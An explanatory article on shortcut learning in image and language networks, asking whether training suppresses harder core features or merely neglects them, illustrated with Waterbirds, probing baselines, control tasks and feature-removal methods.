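# Suppressed or Ignored: What Happens to Harder Features in Networks That Rely on Shortcuts

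## Two ways a network can fail to use a reliable feature

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the answers that come with the examples. Shortcut learning occurs when those outputs come to depend on an easy cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a medical case in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on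 metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

In such cases, the data usually also contained a more reliable feature than the cue, such as the shape of the cat or the state of the lung. The wrong answer looks the same whether the network lost some or all of that feature between input and output, or kept it intact until the final step of the computation, where the easy cue outweighed it.

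### The Waterbirds dataset

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds labels a gull in front of a bamboo forest "landbird". The gull is clearly visible, but nearly every forest in the training photographs had a landbird in front of it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset, Waterbirds, that provokes this failure on purpose. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind stand on the matching background and 5% on the other. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper that uses the same images,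 lists the counts:

| Bird and background | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Each row is a *group*, a set of examples that share both a label and a background. The first and last rows are the majority groups, where background and label agree; the middle two are the minority groups. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. A land background therefore predicts the label more reliably than a water background does, and the 56 waterbirds on land are the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds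 in the test set, because a few dozen images would have given too rough an estimate for the rare groups.

The bird is the *core feature* because it determines the label in every situation of interest. The background is the *shortcut feature*, which many papers call a "spurious feature". It is easier to extract and correlates with the label only in the training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. It defines one feature as a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first, and tests for this by measuring performance on examples where the two conflict. In Waterbirds, those examples are the minority groups.

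Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over the *n* training examples,

(1/n) · Σ loss(network output for example i, label i),

where the loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Every example counts equally in this average, so the waterbirds on land make up about one part in 86 of it. A classifier that responded to the background alone would be right on 95% of the training images. It would also be wrong on every minority image, which is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all the groups. For the background-only classifier that figure is zero.

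Real networks do better than that, though not by as much as their averages suggest. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, weighted by each group's share of the training set, and 60.0% in the worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it fitted these exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new birds. When they stopped training after a single pass over the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

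Small differences between scores on Waterbirds deserve little weight because some of its labels are incorrect, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their own experiments use the standard, uncorrected labels.

### Predictivity and availability

The bird predicts the label better than the background does, so networks would rely more on the bird if only predictive accuracy mattered. To explain why networks depart from this, Hermann and colleagues separate two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature agrees with the label in the training data, which in Waterbirds is 95% for the background and, labelling errors aside, 100% for the bird. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

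They varied availability in artificial data by amplifying a feature, which is like repeating it or widening its range, or by hiding it behind random nonlinear layers that a network has to undo. In pictures, the nearest equivalent to amplification is the number of pixels a feature covers, and a background usually covers more pixels than a bird. Their networks preferred a less predictive feature to a more predictive one when the less predictive feature had a large enough advantage in availability.

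A feature's availability and its correlation with the label are easy to set independently in artificial data but harder to separate in practice. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability was higher when its correlation with the label was higher.

### The feature extractor and the last layer

Availability helps to explain why a network relies on the background instead of the bird, but not where in the network the failure occurs. To find out, researchers divide the network into two parts. Everything before the *last layer* is the *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the *representation*. In ResNet-50, the list has 2,048 numbers. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the network picks the class with the highest score.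 The last layer can only compute these weighted sums, so any more complicated computation has to happen in the feature extractor.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that this account of weighing and adding features fits Waterbirds rather well. They ran a trained network on the test images, then on the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for its two parts. So the bird and the background each contribute a term to the score, and when the network misclassifies a minority image, the background's term was larger.

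A small bird term can have two causes. To tell them apart, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen feature, here the type of bird, from the frozen representation. The probe's accuracy is the feature's *decodability*.

*Suppression* means that a feature is less decodable from the trained network than from a stated baseline, usually the same network before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) makes this comparison. An untrained network can serve as a baseline because layers with random weights still pass on much of their input, so a probe can often decode the feature well above chance.

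*Neglect* means that a feature is decodable from the representation but has too little influence on the decision.

By these definitions, a feature can be both suppressed and neglected. This happens if its decodability falls from 99% to 90% during training and the last layer gives what remains almost no weight. A feature can also be neither, as when a probe recovers it with 55% accuracy both before and after training. The network didn't lose this feature, because it never encoded much of it.

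### A worked example with two features

Suppose the representation has only two entries. Let z_c stand for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and z_s for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The extractor delivers both values exactly, and the last layer has weights 1 and 2:

score = 1 · z_c + 2 · z_s

A positive score means "waterbird".

| Image | z_c | z_s | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
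|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +3, correct | +1, correct |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3, correct | −1, correct |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1, wrong | +1, correct |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | +1, wrong | −1, correct |

In this pure case of neglect, the original weights misclassify every conflict example, and changing them to (1, 0) corrects all of them without changing the extractor. Any pair works if the bird's weight is greater than the absolute value of the background's, even (2.1, 2).

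The weights 1 and 2 are an assumption. If ERM had only these two entries and ran long enough, it would give the bird the larger weight, since only the bird fits every training example. A real representation has many more entries, and some of them probably respond to details found in a single photograph. A last layer can use those entries to fit all 240 exceptions in the training set and still weight the background heavily, which would explain perfect training accuracy alongside 60.0% accuracy in the worst test group.

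Now change the extractor so that the first entry is

h = 0.1 · z_c + ε,

where ε is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trained classifier normally computes without randomness, so the noise stands for everything else in the picture that moves the same entry, such as the bird's pose or the light. Test the network on equal numbers of all four kinds of image, so that the background gives no hint about the bird. The best rule left is to go by the sign of h. It is right with probability Φ(0.1), or about 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin would manage 50%. No other last layer can improve on this, and neither can a more elaborate classifier on top of the same two entries. If a probe on the untrained network had recovered the bird with 80% accuracy, say, then training has suppressed it.

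The change barely affects the outputs. With weights (1, 2), the first network is wrong on 100% of conflict examples and the second on 97%. After retraining, the first network is perfect with weights (1, 0), while the second scores 54% in every group, including the majority groups where it used to score 98%.

The noise, not the factor of 0.1, limits how accurately the bird can be decoded. Without the noise, the first entry would be exactly 0.1 · z_c, and its sign would identify the bird without error, even though the original last layer would still fail on conflict examples (0.1 − 2 = −1.9 for a waterbird on land). In general, the best possible accuracy is Φ(a/σ), where a is the size of the signal and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so a signal of 0.1 with noise of 0.05 can be decoded with about 98% accuracy.

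Weak signals also add up. If each of the 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50 representation contained a signal about the bird of strength 0.1, plus independent unit-variance noise, each entry alone would identify the bird barely better than chance, but their sum would identify it almost perfectly. Evidence for suppression therefore has to come from a probe on the whole representation.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use the division into extractor and classifier to apportion the error. They compare a network trained on skewed data, where the shortcut predicts the label, with one trained on clean data, where it does not. Between the two they place a hybrid: the skewed network's extractor with a classifier trained on clean data. With all errors measured on clean test images,

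skewed error − clean error = (skewed error − hybrid error) + (hybrid error − clean error).

The first bracket is the extra error that a new classifier removes, and it corresponds to neglect. The second is the extra error that remains because of the extractor. Tsoy and Konstantinov call it core feature forgetting, and it amounts to suppression measured against a cleanly trained network. If the clean network makes no errors, the first toy network has 50 points of extra error, all in the first bracket. The second toy network has about 49, with 3 in the first bracket and 46 in the second. The error in real networks divides less neatly, and either bracket can be negative.

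### Why the difference matters

Repairing neglect takes little data or computation. *Last-layer retraining* freezes the extractor and fits a new last layer on held-out data, which amounts to logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and use held-out data that represent all groups equally. On Waterbirds, about 500 images were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Even with 1.2 million images, the fitting took minutes on a single graphics processor once the extractor had processed each image. Hill and colleagues state that the method requires ERM to have learned both the core and the shortcut feature, and the fault to lie in the last layer's excessive reliance on the shortcut.

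If that precondition fails, the extractor itself must change, which means retraining much or all of the network with different data or a different objective. One such objective, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues adopted it from earlier work and combined it with strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The method needs a group label for every training image. A practitioner who mistakes neglect for suppression does all this work unnecessarily, and one who makes the opposite mistake ends up with something like the 54% classifier.

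Two influential papers seemed to disagree about which condition is more common. Hermann and Lampinen asked in 2020 whether task-irrelevant information is "suppressed, or just ignored", and concluded that training actively suppresses features the network does not use, in some cases even features that predict the label perfectly. In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues reported that networks often learn the core feature even when they rely on the shortcut, "contrary to recent findings", among which they cited Hermann and Lampinen's paper. Much of the conflict arises because the papers used different standards. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a feature was less decodable than in an untrained network, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether enough of it remained to classify well. A feature can become less decodable during training and still be decodable enough for good classification.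 The data also differed. Hermann and Lampinen used synthetic images and strings of bits, while Kirichenko and colleagues used mostly established benchmarks and, for Waterbirds, a network already trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that one can construct examples in which training suppresses a predictive feature.

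## How to tell whether a feature is represented, decodable or used

Saying that a network "has learned" the bird can mean three things. It can mean that the kind of bird is represented, so that it could be worked out from the activations with unlimited computing power. It can mean that the kind of bird is decodable, so that a given type of probe, such as a linear classifier, can recover it from the activations. Or it can mean that the bird is used, so that the network's decision depends on it. Each claim needs its own test, because a feature can be represented in a form that a given probe cannot recover, and a probe can recover a feature that the network doesn't use.

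### Information that a probe can use

Suppose a representation has two entries, u and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image shows a waterbird exactly when the two are equal. No weighted sum of u and v separates the waterbirds, at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the landbirds, at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and the best straight line classifies only three of the four combinations correctly. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns weights of zero and does no better than chance. A probe with one hidden layer can classify all four combinations correctly, but the network's own last layer cannot, because it is linear.

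Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this distinction a precise form. Let Z be the representation, Y the feature, and V the set of predictors that an observer may use, for example all logistic regressions. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The uncertainty that remains once the observer knows Z is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach:

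H_V(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log₂ f[Z](Y), over all f in V.

The *usable information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with predicting Y without Z:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

In the example, the uncertainty without the representation is 1 bit. Logistic regression leaves it at 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero. A probe with one hidden layer can reduce it to almost zero, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, which is what "carrying information" means in the first of the three claims. To estimate usable information, a researcher trains a probe, measures its average loss on held-out examples and subtracts this from the loss of the best constant guess. Most probing studies report the probe's accuracy instead.

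Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. The layers of a trained classifier are normally deterministic functions of the image, so none of them can contain more information about the bird than the pixels do. Usable information can increase, because a network that learns a feature makes it easier to decode. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

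By the same reasoning, a failed probe does not prove that information is absent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but little usable information. If a linear probe gets worse during training, the network may have discarded information about the bird or only encoded it in a less linear form. Any probe that reliably beats chance on held-out examples shows that the information is present, but showing that it is gone takes stronger evidence, such as identical activations for images that differ only in the bird. Linearly usable information matters most for shortcut learning because the last layer, whether original or retrained, can use only that.

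### The probe procedure and its baselines

A researcher fits the probe to one layer's activations for one set of images and tests it on another set. Hermann and Lampinen used a single linear layer with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, as the probe. Kirichenko and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

Several choices, including which layer to probe, can change the conclusion. Hermann and Lampinen probed three layers of AlexNet, an older image network, and found that decodability fell from the last convolutional layer to the fully connected layers after it, even before training. A feature that is easy to decode from an earlier layer may be hard to decode from the last one, so showing that the last layer ignores a feature requires probing that layer's input.

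A probe for the bird can score 95% on data as skewed as the Waterbirds training set by relying on the background, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained their probes on groups of equal size and reported the worst group's accuracy. With 2,048 numbers per image, a linear probe can also fit almost any labelling of about 2,000 images, so high training accuracy is weak evidence that the feature is represented. A probe trained on too few examples may also miss a feature that a larger sample would reveal.

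Finally, a probe's accuracy needs a stronger baseline than chance, such as the accuracy of probes on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested linear probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish their accuracy from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, their accuracy was distinguishable only at the middle layers. According to the paper, the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors that enter the network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one therefore measures what training changed rather than how much information a layer contains.

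Features learned for the shortcut may also help with the core feature, which can be checked by training a network only on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Dominoes, a family of datasets whose images have two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut, and the bottom half shows a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, which is the core feature. They trained a network on the top halves alone and then fitted a new last layer on complete images. When the bottom half was another handwritten digit, this gave 92.5% accuracy, so a probe accuracy of 90% on that dataset would not be evidence that a network had learned anything from the bottom half.

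A network trained on the core feature alone gives an estimate of the best probe accuracy to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe recovers the core feature with 80% accuracy from the network under study, 85% from an untrained network, 70% from a network trained only on the shortcut and 98% from one trained only on the core feature, where chance is 50%. The feature is then decodable from the network under study, and more so than training on the shortcut alone would explain. It is also suppressed relative to the untrained network, and the probe's accuracy is 18 points below the estimated best.

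### Control tasks

A high score can reflect the probe's abilities more than the representation's content. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. They measured this flexibility on ELMo, a language model, with probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorize the tag of each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

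| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on memorization, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Using less training data also made part-of-speech probes more selective, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. A nonlinear probe is still sometimes the right choice. On the harder task of finding the word each word grammatically depends on, nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, which suggests that some information about sentence structure is not linearly accessible.

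Selectivity can also reveal an effect of training that accuracy hides. Linear probes for part of speech were about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained counterpart (96.3%), but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, while those on the trained layer have to rely on something closer to part of speech itself.

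A random labelling is not always a fair control. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. But a representation that identifies each word determines any label that depends only on the word, even a random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

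For Waterbirds, a control task could split the bird species into two classes at random. If a probe learned that split as easily as the real one, the representation would encode species but not specifically the distinction between waterbirds and landbirds.

### Decodable features that the task does not need

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the feature the probe finds. To study this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a chosen feature could not help with the task. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and could not help the networks choose an answer.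 They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large samples of the full collection.

Ravichander and colleagues then probed all the networks for the three features, using sentences in which the features varied. Chance accuracy was 50%. Across four ways of encoding a sentence, probes scored 72.4% to 82.8% on the networks that did not need the feature and 72.7% to 82.9% on the comparison networks. The largest gap between a network and its counterpart was 2.6 points. Much of the information about the features came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, probes on those that did not need the feature still scored 61% to 71%, again about the same as on the comparison networks.

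In another test, which used artificial strings, the task depended only on the first letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this irrelevant information.

The sentence experiment shows that a decodable feature can be useless for the task. It doesn't quite show that the feature has no effect on the outputs, because a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to one in the present tense. A researcher has to change the feature and observe the output to determine whether it has an effect.

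Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches plus a summary token, from which this one computed its answer. Huang and Chang used activation patching, copying the activations of single patches from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe on patches that contained a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same kind of patch were much less accurate, yet copying its activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. Low decodability at one place in a network therefore doesn't rule out influence on the output.

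### Changing the input

The simplest test of whether a network uses a harder feature is to make the shortcut uninformative. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a classifier that relies only on the background averages 50% accuracy on each kind. Accuracy reliably above that must come from using the bird.

However, a feature can have a small influence on the score without affecting accuracy. In the earlier two-feature example, where the score was 1 · z_c + 2 · z_s, changing the bird always moves the score by 2 but never changes its sign, so accuracy on balanced data is exactly 50%. A researcher could detect the bird's influence by swapping the bird, keeping the background fixed and recording the scores.

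Researchers can also remove the shortcut from the input. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with uniform grey, which raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. The same change raised it from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained on Waterbirds without any minority examples. A network trained on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

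This test uses no new classifier, so a good result shows that the original last layer already weights the bird in the right direction. In the two-feature example, removing the background sets z_s to 0 and leaves z_c as the score, which gives the correct answer for every image. The result does not show that the bird decides the answer when the background is present, and the 73.8% and 38.4% indicate that it often doesn't.

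### The blank-input problem

All of this assumes that a blank region contributes nothing to the score. That may be false on Dominoes, where Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top half of each image. They explain that a handwritten 1 typically has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty top half as a 1.

Suppose the blank gives z_s = −0.8 instead of 0. With the same weights, the score is z_c − 1.6, which is negative whatever the bottom half shows. The network then gives the same answer for every image, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, as it would be if the network had no information about the bottom half.

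The problem mainly makes failures hard to interpret. A blank is the same in every image, so a network that gets both classes right must be using the rest of the picture. When a network gets one class wrong, it may lack the core feature or be responding to the blank. The scores can still help, because in this example they remain 2 points higher for one class than for the other. Kirichenko and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the images complete and training a probe on balanced groups.

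Blanking out parts of ordinary photographs also misleads networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It made such errors whether they hid the most important regions, the least important or random ones. Researchers can remove regions more cleanly with vision transformers, by dropping the unwanted patches from the input. Retraining ResNets with half of the patches blacked out reduced the bias, but any test then measures the retrained network and not the original. Pasting in a random background avoids blanks, and leaves the shortcut in the image but makes it uninformative.

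### Removing the feature from the activations

A researcher can also delete the feature inside the network instead of changing the input. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, remove the directions the classifier relies on, and repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. They then pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and measure how its output changes. One control removes the same number of random directions to see how much harm any removal would do. Another supplies the correct value of the property again and retrains the later layers to see whether performance recovers.

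Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT's word predictions. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy essentially unchanged (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, a small sample, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at the end.

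The method can remove far more than its target. To remove grammatical dependency, it deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's representation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried two more precise methods. With one, mean projection, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94.1%. BERT therefore does use this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues measured.

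The directions a probe weights most heavily also may not be the ones that affect the network's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

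A network may still use a feature even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways can each produce the same output, so one compensates when a researcher disables another. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on nested brackets and could decode each bracket's nesting depth. Deleting the directions that represented depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by 97 percentage points. However, further interventions indicated that information about depth helps determine where that link points.

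The test is easier to interpret just before the last layer. That layer only computes weighted sums, so it can't use a feature once a researcher has removed all linear information about it.

### Verdicts for the core feature

| Outcome | Verdict it permits |
|---|---|
| A linear probe on the last layer's input does as well as on a core-only network, but the network fails on conflict examples | Neglect |
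| The probe scores lower than on an untrained network | Suppression, possibly together with neglect of what remains |
| The probe scores above chance but no higher than on a shortcut-only network | Some information is present, with no evidence that the network learned the core feature |
| A linear probe fails and a selective nonlinear probe succeeds | The information is present, but no last layer can make good use of it |
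| Every probe fails | The feature is not decodable with these probes; this is suppression only if the baseline scores higher |
| Accuracy is above chance when the shortcut is uninformative | The decision depends at least partly on the core feature |
| With the shortcut removed from the input, the network gets both classes right | The last layer weights the core feature in the right direction; neglect if conflict examples still fail |
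| With the shortcut removed from the input, the network favors one class | None: the core feature may be missing, or the blank may act as a cue |
| Removing the feature from the activations changes more decisions than removing random directions | The network uses the feature, provided the removal was precise |
| Removing the feature from the activations changes nothing | No evidence of use at that layer; earlier use or a second pathway remains possible |

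## Evidence that training weakens harder features in the representation

The evidence that training suppresses features comes mainly from experiments Hermann and Lampinen published in 2020. They used synthetic data because nobody controls how often shape, texture and color agree with the label in a collection like ImageNet. They trained each network from random weights, so they could probe it before and after training and compare the results.

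### Features the task does not need

Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They drew every combination 100 times, at random positions and angles, for 100,000 images. Their Navon images, based on a 1977 psychology experiment, show a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

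Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature, the target, while the other features varied independently of it. For Trifeature, they trained on 3,430 images with seven values of each feature. The held-out images contained new values of the non-target features, so a network trained on color had to recognize it on unfamiliar shapes. They then froze each network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers.

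The probes could decode a lot before training. In Trifeature, where chance is 14.3%, they recovered color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. In the Navon images, where chance is 4.3%, they recovered both letters from the same layer with over 60% accuracy.

Training made the target feature more decodable wherever there was room for improvement. It made the other features less decodable than in the untrained network, though still decodable above chance. This held for both architectures and both sets of images. By the definition used here, training partly suppressed the irrelevant features without hurting performance on the task.

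This result does not hold for every task. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports on networks trained to estimate spatial properties of an object, such as its distance or rotation. Although these networks did not have to estimate the object's category, probes usually decoded it much better from them than from untrained networks. Varying an irrelevant feature more during training also made it easier to decode from the intermediate layers. One possible explanation is that judging how far an object has turned requires some information about what the object is, whereas knowing the color of a Trifeature object does not help with its shape.

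### Two features that both predict the label

In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen made two features perfectly correlated. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify the images by shape, color or both. They then probed the trained networks on images in which the features were independent again.

After training, color was much more decodable than shape, and shape was much more decodable than texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. The untrained networks showed the same order, which suggests that training favors the more available feature.

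The harder feature was sometimes less decodable after training than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape, when paired with color, in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. It happened to texture, when paired with shape, only in the last convolutional layer. Hermann and Lampinen report no such drop in AlexNet's second fully connected layer, which feeds the last layer, but decodability there was already lower before training. The ResNet-50 result is stronger evidence because shape fell below its untrained level in the layer that feeds the classifier directly.

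They also weakened the agreement between the two features, so that one still predicted the label perfectly and the second matched it in 10% to 90% of cases. After training, the second feature was generally as decodable as in the untrained AlexNet or less so, and suppression hardly depended on how often the two features matched. The second feature became slightly more decodable only at 90%.

In all these experiments, the network did not need the feature it suppressed. When color and shape both predict the label perfectly, nothing in the training data marks either as the core feature. A more demanding test is whether an easy feature can suppress one that predicts the label better.

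### An easy feature against a more reliable one

For this test, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the images with strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits contain an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contain a hard one, which depends on whether two particular bits differ (their exclusive-or, or XOR). No weighted sum of the bits can compute it, so a network has to compute it in its hidden layers.

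Each feature agreed with the label with a set probability, called its predictivity, independently of the other feature. Predictivity was always 0.9 for the XOR feature and ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1 for the easy feature. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, with 64 units in its last hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen trained it on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature was uninformative.

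When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the XOR feature. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted toward it, and came to rely on it more than on XOR before the two were equally predictive. This had already happened when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8.

This preference lowers accuracy even on data like the training set. At 0.8, the two features disagree on 26% of examples, and XOR is right on 69% of those (0.18 / 0.26). The best rule is therefore to always follow XOR, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for following the easy feature.

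Hermann and Lampinen then probed the last hidden layer. A linear probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even from networks for which it had been uninformative, but could reliably decode XOR only from networks that used it. To check whether the other networks encoded XOR nonlinearly, they trained probes with a hidden layer of 64 units on 2,048 examples. These probes did only slightly better than linear probes trained on the same examples, and they too failed when the easy feature was highly predictive.

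Individual input bits remained much easier to decode. A probe could recover a single bit from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half did not predict the label. If a probe recovered both bits that define XOR at that rate, with independent errors, combining the two guesses would give the correct XOR 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The representation may therefore have retained some information about XOR, but not in a form that a last layer could use.

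This is the paper's strongest case for suppression. The hard feature was the better predictor, so learning it would have improved the network's predictions. Probes on the input to the last layer failed to decode the hard feature, which means that new weights in that layer would not have helped. The same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples, did learn XOR when the easy feature was uninformative, so the network's size and the number of examples cannot explain the failure by themselves.

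The baseline here has to be the network trained with an uninformative easy feature, because XOR decoding was already at chance in the untrained network and could not get worse. Suppression in this experiment therefore means that the easy feature kept the network from constructing the harder one, whereas with shape and texture, training erased something that was there at the start.

### What the small sample and the choice of layer leave open

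In principle, 256 examples are enough to find the XOR feature. The 16 bits form 120 pairs. The XOR of the right pair agrees with the label on about 230 examples, while the XOR of a wrong pair agrees on about 128, give or take 8. A computer that checked every pair would find the right one immediately.

Gradient training does not search this way, and it had trouble with XOR even when the easy feature had a predictivity of only 0.65. In those runs, the network learned the easy feature first and XOR later, but XOR's decodability and the network's accuracy on it stayed below 80%. With so few examples, a network can also reduce its training loss by memorizing them, which leaves less pressure to find a rule. A larger sample might have changed the outcome.

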